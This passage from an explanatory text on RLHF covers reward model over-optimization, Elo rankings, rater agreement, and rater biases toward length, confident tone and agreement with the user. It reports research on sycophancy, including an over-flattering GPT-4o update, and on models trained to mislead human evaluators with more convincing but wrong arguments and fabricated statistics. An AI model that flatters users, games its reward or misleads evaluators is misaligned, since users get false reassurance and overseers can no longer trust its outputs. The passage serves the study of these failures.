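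This check can't reveal errors that the two reward models share. Both halves came from the same crowdworkers, so if they tended to prefer confident answers, both reward models would learn that preference. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that shared failures made the experiment inconclusive.

Measuring over-optimization precisely would take an enormous number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of human raters. They treated its scores as the truth, used it to label 100,000 comparisons, trained smaller reward models on most of these, and then optimized chat models against the smaller ones. The true score rose at first but later fell while the smaller reward model's score kept rising, which is the pattern called over-optimization.

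They found simple formulas for the curve. One applies to best-of-$n$ sampling, another name for rejection sampling with $n$ candidate answers. If $d$ is the square root of the drift, the gain in true score is

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

where $\alpha$ is how quickly quality improves at first and $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight above) is how quickly the improvement wears off. The gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$ and is gone entirely at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues worked out the formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers per prompt, and it then correctly predicted what happened with 60,000. Reinforcement learning gave a similar rise and fall, with a logarithm in place of the second $d$.

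Random error in the reward model explains part of this. Suppose each score is the answer's true quality plus an independent error, and both vary equally and follow normal curves. An answer that scores 2 points above average will then be only 1 point better than average, on average. Such errors halve the benefit of a higher score, but they don't make higher-scoring answers worse on average. Since the true score did fall, Gao and colleagues inferred that the errors must follow a different pattern or that the chat model was exploiting more systematic faults in the reward model.

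Gao and colleagues' results on the drift penalty fit with Bai and colleagues' doubts about it. A larger penalty made the true score level off sooner, much as stopping training early would have, but it didn't produce a better model for the same amount of drift. Gao and colleagues cautioned that this might depend on their settings. Training the reward models on more comparisons helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 they barely beat chance.

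How much more data helps is clearer now. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a reward model with 70 billion parameters to label up to 300,000 comparisons between answers to 1,000 prompts. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\ K)}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the amount of drift that the developer allows. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. In the simplest case, going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons raises the best achievable gain by only about 12%. In theory, it also justifies about 2.3 more units of drift. Allowing much more than that risks over-optimization, and allowing less wastes some of the data.

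Overoptimization also occurs in methods that don't use a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits direct preference optimization and related methods, with quality measured by GPT-4's choices.

One remedy is to collect new choices on the answers that the improved model writes. Bai and colleagues compared two training runs with equal amounts of helpfulness data. One used about 44,000 comparisons from the base stage, and the other about 15,000 from each of the three stages. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the model trained on data from all three stages, so the benefit didn't come just from having more data.

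All this research on over-optimization concerns how well a reward model imitates its rater. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and Aouad and colleagues, the large reward model was right by definition. Human raters can be wrong, and a reward model that imitated them perfectly would be wrong in the same way.

### Ranking models by win rate and Elo score

To rank finished models, Anthropic had crowdworkers chat with two at once. Each model wrote one answer at every turn, and the worker's choice counted as a win for the model that wrote it. Askell and colleagues randomized which model appeared in position A, and showed text from both at the speed of the slower one so that speed wouldn't reveal which was which. A model's win rate is the share of its comparisons that it wins. As in training, Bai and colleagues left out comparisons in which the worker was unsure.

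With more than two models, researchers usually convert the win rates to Elo scores, a scale borrowed from chess:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(E_A - E_B)/400}}$$

The Elo formula is the Bradley–Terry formula in different units. It uses powers of 10 instead of $e$, and a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. One unit of reward score therefore equals 400 / ln 10, or about 174 Elo points. Bai and colleagues printed the formula without the minus sign, which is correct only if the difference means the opponent's score minus the model's own. If the difference were taken the other way, the formula would predict that the stronger model loses more often. They used the right sign in the formulas they fitted to their data.

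| Win rate | Lead in Elo points | Lead in reward score |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 57% | 49 | 0.28 |
| 64% | 100 | 0.58 |
| 73% | 174 | 1.00 |
| 91% | 400 | 2.30 |

The 57% in the table comes from Anthropic's comparison of its final helpful and harmless model with professional writers. Bai and colleagues hired people with a record of successful writing work to compose nearly ideal conversations between a person and an assistant. Crowdworkers preferred the model's answers to the writers' answers about 57% of the time, a lead of roughly 49 Elo points.

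The researchers advised caution about this result. Many of the writers' questions were easy, and few seemed to have answers of much practical use. One writer, asked about fracking, began by admitting they didn't know exactly how it works. When another conversation turned to the origin of the word "gaol", the model made small mistakes that most readers wouldn't notice without looking them up. Bai and colleagues wrote that once errors become subtle enough, human feedback no longer penalizes them properly.

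The same comparison shows that a ranking from one test may not hold in others. The helpful and harmless model beat the writers 56% of the time in the detailed results, while a model trained only to be helpful beat them 51% of the time. These figures would put the first model about 35 Elo points ahead of the second. Yet in Anthropic's other tests of helpfulness, crowdworkers preferred the helpful-only model. The researchers thought the difference probably came from the writers' prompts, which weren't like the crowdworkers' usual conversations.

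A developer can also check the reward model by converting its scores to Elo points and seeing whether raters agree. The reward model's predictions were considerably too high for the models trained in the online stage. Much of the gap arose because a chat model in training added one answer to a conversation that other models had written, while in the test the two competing models wrote every answer. Leads may also not add up. If A leads B by 2 and B leads C by 2, the formula gives A a lead of 4 over C, but Bai and colleagues expected the real lead to be smaller.

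### The same raters at both ends

Crowdworkers from the same pool supplied the training data and judged the finished models. This is a fair way to find out whether training gave those people more of what they like, but it doesn't reliably show whether they like the right things, because if they make the same mistake in both roles, they will prefer a model that has learned it.

In the ibuprofen example, three out of four raters prefer the friendly answer. Their choices give it a reward model score 1.1 higher than the other answer's, and the chat model learns to write answers like it. If the developer then compares the trained model with one that mentions the bleeding risk, the same raters choose the trained model's answer 75% of the time, which gives it a lead of 191 Elo points. The training data, the reward model and the ranking all favor answers that leave out the bleeding risk.

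Raters can also fail to see a real improvement. Askell and colleagues compared models of different sizes using about 6,000 choices made by crowdworkers. Elo scores rose steadily with model size between about 200 million and 13 billion parameters, but hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion. The researchers didn't believe the two largest models were equally capable, and attributed their similar scores to the crowdworkers' limited training and incentive to finish quickly.

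A developer can avoid this circularity by using tests that don't depend on the raters' taste. Bai and colleagues ran their models on several question sets with known answers, and RLHF improved the large models' results on all of them except TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. Large models also improved on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. So the training did more than make answers look good to crowdworkers, but a hospital can't infer from these results whether the model will notice a drug interaction.

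The same difficulty can arise when the ratings come from ordinary users instead of crowdworkers. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it too eager to please. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards, and it believes that the changes in the update together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It then tested the model with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by measures such as thumbs-up ratings and choices between side-by-side answers. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after the rollout was complete.

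### Practice in 2025 and 2026

In the same account, OpenAI said it first trained the models in ChatGPT to imitate ideal answers written by people or other models, then used reinforcement learning with rewards from several sources. These rewards covered whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like them. The weight given to each reward affects how the model behaves, and the GPT-4o update shows that adding a new reward can do harm by weakening the influence of an old one.

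AI models now make some of the choices, as they did for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. The resulting assistant was less evasive than models trained on human judgments of harm, and crowdworkers preferred it. AI labels are cheap, and anyone can read and criticize the written principles behind them. But a labeling model that overlooks the warfarin will make the same choice as a crowdworker who overlooks it.

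Another approach, used in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), is to give each prompt its own rubric of weighted criteria and base the reward on which criteria the answer meets. A rubric for the ibuprofen question might give 5 points for naming the bleeding risk, 2 for suggesting a safer alternative and 1 for explaining when to see a doctor. The blunt answer would get 7 of the 8 points and the friendly one none. The method works here only if the rubric's author thought to include drug interactions.

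The paper treats rewards for checkable answers, such as the solution to a math problem or a program that passes its tests, as a special case of a rubric with one criterion. Reinforcement learning on such answers is well established, and rubrics extend it to questions without one correct answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, describes work that combined checkable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open questions and got better results than with either alone. Rubrics can also help when a correct answer exists. Another project used them to penalize faulty steps in mathematical reasoning that checking only the final answer would have missed.

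These research results don't establish how much of any commercial model's training uses rubrics. Journalists have reported that professionals have been hired to write rubrics, which suggests considerable demand.

Anthropic still uses human comparisons. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, published with the models in June 2026, the company wrote that crowdworkers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". The section on these workers doesn't give the number of choices or explain how they are used in training. According to the same document, the later training aims to produce an assistant that acts on the values in Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how the model should behave. In 2022, by contrast, the company let its raters decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant.

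OpenAI says it also uses people's choices to test models before release, checking users' side-by-side comparisons along with tests on fixed datasets, safety evaluations and hands-on trials by its own experts. After the GPT-4o update, the company committed to blocking a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when users' choices favor the new model.

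## Checking whether raters agree

Developers who use people's choices to train a model or decide whether to release it should know whether other raters would choose the same way. After collecting its data, Anthropic checked this on about 320 comparisons it had kept out of training. Its researchers and crowdworkers picked the same answer only about 63% of the time, while random choices would match 50% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor compared with the 73–77% that Stiennon and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues had reported at OpenAI.

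Agreement depends heavily on how hard the comparisons are, so Anthropic's crowdworkers weren't necessarily worse judges. In Stiennon and colleagues' work on summaries, agreement ranged from about 65% for the least proficient raters on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most proficient on the easiest. Even OpenAI's researchers agreed with one another only 73% of the time, excluding comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Bai and colleagues suspected that their 320 comparisons were a poor sample, since their reward model was several percentage points less accurate on them than on the full test set.

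Agreement also depends on what raters are asked. For *RMB* (2024), a set of tests for reward models, students agreed 70% of the time about which answer was more helpful and 86% of the time about which was more harmless. Agreement in OpenAI's first attempt, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, was no better than in Anthropic's. Researchers and hired raters chose the same one of four texts 44% of the time in a sentiment task and 38% in a summary task. Chance would give 25%, so kappa was about 0.25 and 0.17, compared with 0.26 for Anthropic's 63%.

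### From agreement to accuracy

Suppose every comparison has one correct choice, both raters make it with the same probability $q$, and their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.63$$

This gives $q \approx 0.755$, so each rater would be right about 75.5% of the time. (The other solution is 24.5%, because two raters who are usually wrong agree just as often.) By the same calculation, 73% agreement implies 84% accuracy, and 77% implies 87%.

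The assumptions may not hold, because raters may differ in accuracy and comparisons differ in difficulty. If Anthropic's researchers were right 90% of the time, the crowdworkers must have been right only 66% of the time to produce the same 63% agreement. Or suppose 26% of comparisons are so easy that everyone gets them right, and everyone guesses on the rest. Two raters will still agree 63% of the time, but each will be right only 63% of the time. The difference matters to a developer deciding whether to pay for more raters. With independent errors and equal difficulty, the majority of three raters would be right about 85% of the time. If raters are guessing on the hard comparisons, the majority will be right only 63% of the time, however many raters vote.

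Shared mistakes count as agreement too, as when two crowdworkers both overlook the warfarin.

Stiennon and colleagues' data allow a rough check of the independence assumption. Their raters agreed on 72% of comparisons. If all errors were independent, this implies that each rater was right 83% of the time, and the majority choice of three raters should match an equally accurate researcher's choice about 78% of the time. The team measured 77%, up from 72% for a single rater.

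So extra raters helped about as much as the simple model predicts, but that doesn't show that the outvoted raters were wrong. The arithmetic is the same if one person in six wants a different kind of summary. Another of the team's results suggests that many disagreements weren't matters of taste. When researchers discussed comparisons with each other, their agreement rose to about 95%. One researcher may have pointed out a detail the other had missed, although one may also have just given way to the other.

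### Slips, unsettled preferences and real differences

Raters may disagree because someone made a mistake, because someone had no settled preference, or because they want different things. A developer can look for mistakes by giving raters the same comparison again, after enough others that they won't remember it. If a rater has no settled preference, the choice may change when the developer rewords the question or swaps the order of the answers. If raters want different things, each should keep making the same choices, and knowing who is choosing should make the choice easier to predict.

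Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argued that many of the responses used in RLHF may not reflect genuine preferences. They drew on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's finding in the 1960s that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave what looked like random answers, as if they had no opinion but answered anyway. To see whether this happens when people rate chat models, Ghafouri and colleagues searched two existing datasets for raters who had scored the same or similar material twice. Both tests used absolute ratings on scales of about 100 points, not pairwise comparisons.

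The test of whether raters repeat their own scores used PRISM, a collection of scored conversations with chat models. Out of 683 near-duplicate pairs, 136 had scores at least 15 points apart, but in about half of these the two answers weren't identical. In 44 of the 136, the same person had scored the same answer from the same model differently. One rater gave a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

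The researchers judged that 25 of the 44 cases involved no real preference. One was the greeting, since nobody could plausibly hold such strong and varying views about it. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot. For example, a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model was rated 87 and then 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. Four cases looked like carelessness or confusion, and one like a real but unsettled view. These labels are interpretations, and a careless click would explain the greeting's ratings equally well. The researchers classified only inconsistent cases, so the counts don't show how common inconsistency is.

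Ghafouri and colleagues used ratings from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) to check whether raters score a request the same way when it is reworded. *PluriHarms* had 100 people rate how harmful each of 150 prompts was, and deliberately included many borderline ones. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that seemed to make the same request in different words. In 16.7% of 281 cases, a rater's two scores for a pair were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

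The average scores suggest that raters' scores shifted for more than one reason. The reactor prompts averaged 80 and 65, so the wording moved people in the same direction, and some may reasonably have thought that ignoring alarms was worse. Two questions about reverse-engineering software averaged 48 and 49, yet 22% of raters scored them more than 30 points apart. Those shifts canceled out in the averages, as random slips would. Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same prompt twice, so the data can't separate the effect of wording from ordinary inconsistency.

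A rater's scores can change without changing their choice, since a generous mood can raise the scores of both options, as Thurstone noted. But Ghafouri and colleagues point to experiments from the 1970s in which people chose one option and then gave the other a higher number, so choosing isn't simply a less noisy way to measure the same preference as scoring.

A rater's choice can also change for a good reason, such as a new belief about what the system can do. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) give the example of a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer one away from it. A rater may prefer the short road if they expect the trained car to drive perfectly, but the longer one if they expect it to make mistakes. In the researchers' study with human raters, changing the raters' beliefs about the system's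 abilities significantly changed their preferences.

There is also evidence that raters differ in lasting ways. In PluriHarms, raters who had experienced more online toxicity tended to see more harm, while more educated, male or liberal raters tended to see less. Demographic and psychological traits explained only 2.3% of the variation in scores, or 6.9% when Li and colleagues allowed the traits to interact, while features of the prompts explained 27%. Still, safety models predicted ratings better once the researchers adapted them to individual raters. Some of that gain could come from accounting for raters who score everything higher or lower than others do, which wouldn't affect how each rater compares two items.

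Ouyang and colleagues divided their raters into five groups, trained reward models on the choices of four groups and tested how well the models predicted the choices of the fifth. The models predicted 69.6% of the new raters' choices, compared with 72.4% for the raters they were trained on. Most of what the models learned therefore applied to both sets of raters, though all the raters had followed the same instructions.

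Checking raters' consistency doesn't cost much. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between. In their example, 5% repetition adds $250 to a $5,000 budget. Stiennon and colleagues took 10–20% of each rater's comparisons from a shared pool to measure agreement. They also kept including comparisons between human-written summaries and those of one fixed model to see whether raters' standards drifted, and found little change.

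### Removing inconsistent raters

An obvious remedy is to drop the raters who contradict themselves. Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing inconsistent raters from PluriHarms reverses the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts. They measured each rater's inconsistency, split the raters at the median, repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt, and counted a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful".

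The figure of 18.6% for labels reversed by removing inconsistent raters is probably too high. According to the paper's appendix, labels changed for 17 of the 150 prompts (11.3%) when only the more consistent raters voted, and for 11 (7.3%) when only the less consistent ones did. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of these two results. If so, removing inconsistent raters would reverse about 11% of the labels.

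A bigger problem is that the researchers' measure of inconsistency doesn't test whether a rater gives the same answer twice. They divided the variance of all a rater's scores within one theme, such as self-harm, by the variance of that rater's scores on randomly chosen prompts. A rater who gives 10 to a question about the research literature on self-harm and 90 to a request for methods looks less consistent than one who scores every self-harm prompt at 90, but may have read more carefully.

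The raters who looked more consistent also gave harm scores 13 points higher on average, and the correlation between inconsistency and average harm score was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that unstable judgments tend to be more permissive. But people who see less harm in borderline prompts may be drawing finer distinctions, in which case the filter removes their view and leaves the stricter one. Demographic and psychological traits barely predicted inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude a particular social group, but it could still exclude a minority opinion. A fairer filter would repeat identical prompts and drop people only for contradicting themselves.

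The researchers left open whether their filter would improve a reward model. Stiennon and colleagues had tried similar filtering and found that leaving out workers with low agreement didn't help. Choices that raters felt unsure about were less useful than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than removing them.

Other researchers have kept the disputed comparisons and reversed their labels. *RLTHF* (2025) flipped the 25% of labels in Anthropic's dataset that differed from its own model's predictions, and chat models trained on the flipped data improved more than those trained on the original. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports a similar gain for reward models after flipping the 20% of labels with the lowest estimated preference strength. The 25% is close to the 24.5% error rate implied by Anthropic's 63% agreement, so many of these labels may well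 have been wrong. But the predictions of a model trained on the majority's choices will also differ from the labels of well-informed raters in the minority. In the ibuprofen example, flipping would turn the one choice in four that favored the warning into another vote for the friendly answer.

### Pooling raters who want different things

Consistency checks don't detect when raters interpret the question differently, because each rater can still be consistent. Suppose three people compare three answers about back pain. Answer A explains the causes, B sets out an exercise plan, and C is sympathetic and suggests a short walk.

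| Rater | Meaning of "helpful" | Order of preference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | informative | A, B, C |
| 2 | practical | B, C, A |
| 3 | supportive | C, A, B |

Two of the three raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Each answer wins half of its comparisons, so the Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same score and predicts a 50% chance of either answer winning in every pair. These equal scores don't match any rater's preferences, since each rater has a clear order.

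In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't in the reward model's input, such as who the rater is. They prove that if raters compare all pairs equally often, standard training ranks answers by the average share of comparisons each one wins. This is equivalent to a voting rule called the Borda count, under which people can sometimes gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

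A vote of this kind doesn't measure how much the outcome matters to each person. In the paper's example, a chatbot helps students apply to college, and most of its users come from high-income families. These users would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help low-income students pay for college. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, and including the information makes the answer worth 1 unit less to each of them and 20 units more to each low-income student. Including it then adds 3.2 units of value per user on average. But 80% of the choices favor the answer without it, so the reward model scores that answer about 1.4 higher.

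More comparisons wouldn't help. If the benefit to low-income students were 2 units instead of 20, every student would make the same choice as before, but leaving the information out would be better on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that even unlimited comparisons can't always reveal which answer has the higher average value. They also showed that pooling gives the right order if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same distribution for every answer. Differences due to students' incomes don't meet this condition, though ordinary slips may come close.

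Anthropic's data also contain a hidden context, because a reward model trained on both sets of comparisons has no input showing whether the rater was judging helpfulness or harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the effect of this using jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a model into giving a harmful answer. A reward model trained only on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher 52% of the time, one trained only on harmlessness 4%, and one trained on both 25%. They then trained reward models that give each answer a range of possible scores. When they ranked answers by the bottom of the range instead of the middle, one of these models ranked the harmful answer higher 13% of the time, down from 32%, with no loss of accuracy on helpfulness.

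Forcing raters to choose one answer can also hide agreement. Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, had 20 Malaysians accept or reject three answers to each of 107 prompts, with three people judging each prompt. A question about the year of Malaysia's independence, for example, could defensibly be answered with 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, and picking a single winner would discard all but one of them.

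That figure is less striking given that participants accepted 65% of all answers. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more answers with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, because they show that people accepted some of the losing answers on coherent practical or cultural grounds. A reward model may score the runner-up only slightly lower than the winner, and the runner-up is lost only later, when training pushes the chat model toward whichever answer scores highest.

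### Training on noisy choices

Developers can reply that a reward model doesn't need every label to be right. Anthropic's largest reward model matched the choices of the company's researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on crowdworkers' choices. Stiennon and colleagues usually collected only one choice per comparison because they wanted as many comparisons as possible.

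Experiments with deliberately corrupted labels support this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) found that reward models' performance hardly changed until 30–40% of the labels were flipped. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with random ones, making roughly a quarter of all the labels wrong. Average accuracy on a standard test fell from 84% to 76%, and it dropped to about chance only when all the labels were random.

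The Bradley–Terry formula explains why. Suppose 90% of raters prefer one answer to another. If a researcher flips 30% of the labels at random, the share falls to 66%. This is still a majority, so the reward model ranks the two answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.2 to about 0.7. During RLHF, the chat model then receives less extra reward for writing the better answer.

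Accuracy can therefore hide the damage from wrong labels. *Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports a test that swapped labels in Anthropic's dataset. Swapping 10% of them lowered the reward model's accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points but reversed its preference on 11% of pairs. The chosen answer's average score lead over the rejected one fell by half when 16% of the labels were wrong for one model, and when 33% were wrong for another.

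These experiments spread the errors evenly, but real raters make more errors on some questions than on others. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) points out that people disagree more about complex or ambiguous prompts. Suppose 2% of a dataset's comparisons depend on a drug interaction, and three out of four raters miss it. Only 1.5% of all the labels are wrong, too few to affect overall accuracy much, but on those questions the reward model learns to prefer the dangerous answer. More labels from the same raters would only strengthen that preference. To find the problem, the developer would have to test the model on those questions separately, using labels from someone who knows the drugs.

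## Finding what raters reward besides quality

Raters will agree with one another if they all miss the same drug interaction, or if they all favor long, confident or flattering answers. In Bai and colleagues' election example, the reward model scored a polished but wrong answer far above an honest "I don't know". The honest answer has 13 words and begins with an apology. The wrong one has about 120, opens with "Sure!", names a government website as its source and, unlike the honest one, attempts what the user asked for. Any of these differences, or several together, could explain the scores, and a single pair of answers isn't enough to tell which.

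### Length and formatting

A longer answer has room for more information, so a rater who prefers it may be right, but a reward model can mistakenly learn to score the length instead of the information. Singhal, Xu and colleagues studied this problem in *A Long Way to Go* (2023), using WebGPT, a dataset of about 19,600 human comparisons between answers to open questions. Raters preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time. Yet when a reward model was trained on these choices, its scores for different answers to the same question had a correlation of 0.72 with length. Training a chat model on those scores lengthened its answers from 100 tokens (words or parts of words) to 230.

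To see how much of the improvement came from length alone, they sorted answers from before and after training by length into groups 20 tokens wide and compared scores within each group. On WebGPT questions, the average score rose by 0.82 overall but by only 0.02 within groups, or 2% of the overall gain. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, the within-group share was 53%. The 2% is rough because training lengthened the WebGPT answers so much that few groups contained answers from both models. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, the answers stayed closer in length, and the share rose to 15%.

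Singhal and colleagues then replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded only closeness to a target length. The model trained this way beat the starting model 56% of the time on WebGPT questions, almost as often as the model trained on human choices (58%). AI judges made these comparisons in place of people, and they may favor length too. But length can't be the whole explanation. When the researchers picked the longest of eight answers from the starting model, their picks were longer than the length-trained model's answers but won only 48% of the time.

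A developer can run the same checks on any set of comparisons by counting how often the longer answer wins, then checking whether the preferred model still wins when the answers are about equally long. The count alone isn't enough, because a 55.7% win rate for longer answers looks harmless.

Later work suggests that reward models can exaggerate or even reverse people's tastes. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) isolated features such as length and structure, and found that reward models and AI judges chose structured answers 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1%. On average, the features it studied correlated at +0.36 with the trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older reward model was biased toward wordy answers to math questions, while some state-of-the-art ones were biased against them.

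### Confident tone

People tend to believe confident statements, and checking them takes effort. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* by instructing five chat models to answer either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers marked the errors in each answer without seeing the instructions, and the researchers checked a sample themselves.

| Instruction to the model | Answers in which crowdworkers found a factual error | Answers in which the researchers found one |
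|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers marked errors less often as the tone became more confident, while the researchers marked them more often. Going by these figures, crowdworkers caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers but only about one in eleven in authoritative ones, even though their instructions told them to check facts on Google or Wikipedia.

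The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their percentages are imprecise. They also acknowledged that their labels weren't strictly unbiased. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, which left fewer claims to get wrong. That could explain why they contained fewer errors, but not why crowdworkers caught a larger share of those errors.

A separate group scored the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5. Authoritative answers scored slightly higher than those written without instructions, and cautious ones scored lowest. Across all the answers, assertiveness and quality correlated at 0.68, though this may be partly because better answers sound more confident.

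A developer can look for this effect in existing data by having someone who knows the subject check a sample of answers, then comparing how many errors the raters missed in confident answers and in cautious ones. A more direct test is to rewrite answers, changing the hedging but not the claims. If raters choose the rewritten answers more often, they are rewarding tone.

### More convincing but no more correct

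If a confident tone hides errors from raters, training on their choices might teach a model to hide errors better. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this in two tasks. In one, a model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge each argument, with access to the story, or ten minutes to judge each program.

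The researchers trained the question-answering model with either a reward model built for the task or a general one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users compare answers from two models. For programs, the reward depended on whether they passed the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had shown that people mostly relied on a few simple tests.

After training, people approved of 6 to 14 percentage points more of the models' answers, but the answers were hardly more often correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, people accepted more of the wrong answers:

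| Task and reward | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The trained question-answering model produced more consistent arguments and more believable fabricated evidence, including statistics. The evaluators still made an effort, using the full three minutes on questions both before and after training and spending slightly longer on the trained model's programs.

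Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the original study's training code cut the stories so short that the model couldn't have worked out the answer in about 86–88% of cases. The reward models never received the stories, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time using full stories, a newer chat model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the tests with people or retrain the programming model.

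The original human results still show that people with limited time accept more wrong answers when the arguments are better. But these results are weak evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such arguments, because a model that can't find the right answer can learn little except how to persuade.

### Agreement with the user

In Anthropic's helpfulness data, the person who wrote the message also chose between the two answers, so an answer that agreed with the user also agreed with the rater. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label how the answers in 15,000 of these comparisons differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, empathy and agreement with the user's views. They estimated how much each feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen when the other features stayed the same.

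None of the 23 features changed the probability that a rater would prefer a response by more than about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, and truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred. A formula using only these features correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices held out for testing, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

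They also tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with a user who is wrong. They collected 266 common misconceptions and wrote messages in which a user stated one and asked for a comment. One answer agreed persuasively, and another explained why the user was wrong. Five crowdworkers compared each pair without internet access. The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less often when the misconception was harder to recognize.

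The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the answer that agreed with the misconception above the explained correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. It scored the agreeing answer above a correction with no explanation for 95% of all the misconceptions, but this result can't be attributed to flattery alone, because the unexplained correction is also shorter and less informative. The crowdworkers' results show how often they preferred a persuasive false answer to a true one, but these results don't measure flattery alone either, because the crowdworkers didn't hold the mistaken beliefs themselves.

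Users are often right, so agreeing with them isn't always a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to label how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim was valid. The grader was applied to Anthropic's data, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment, the five-country dataset in which people chose what they personally preferred. It matched the majority label of three researchers on 92% of test items.

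In 40–70% of comparisons, depending on the dataset, the two answers agreed with the user equally. In the rest, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of the time in Anthropic's data and in Chatbot Arena, but only 52% in Community Alignment. Some of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. The more agreeable answer's margin is its wins minus its losses, as a share of all comparisons. In Anthropic's data, this margin was 14.5 points when the user made a valid factual claim and 3.4 points when the user made an invalid claim about morals or relationships. But for the same kind of invalid claim, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 points in Community Alignment.

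These results undercut the idea that people simply like to be agreed with, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that even justified preferences for agreement could teach a model to agree in general. Developers should therefore have someone label the user's claims as right or wrong before looking at the raters' choices, then count how often raters prefer the response that agrees with a user who is wrong.

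### Adding length to the Bradley–Terry model

Developers can also adjust for style when they rank models. In a style-controlled Bradley–Terry model, the chance of winning depends on the difference in quality scores plus a second term for the difference in style. With length as the style feature, the formula becomes

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-[(s_A - s_B) + \gamma(L_A - L_B)]}}$$

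where $L$ is an answer's length in hundreds of words and $\gamma$ shows how much raters favor each extra hundred. A statistician estimates $\gamma$ and the quality scores together.

Suppose raters compare models X and Y 1,000 times. The two answers are equally long in 400 comparisons, and X's answer is 200 words longer in the other 600.

| X's answer | Comparisons | X's wins | Natural logarithm of X's odds |
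|---|---|---|---|
| Same length as Y's | 400 | 180 (45%) | −0.20 |
| 200 words longer | 600 | 420 (70%) | 0.85 |
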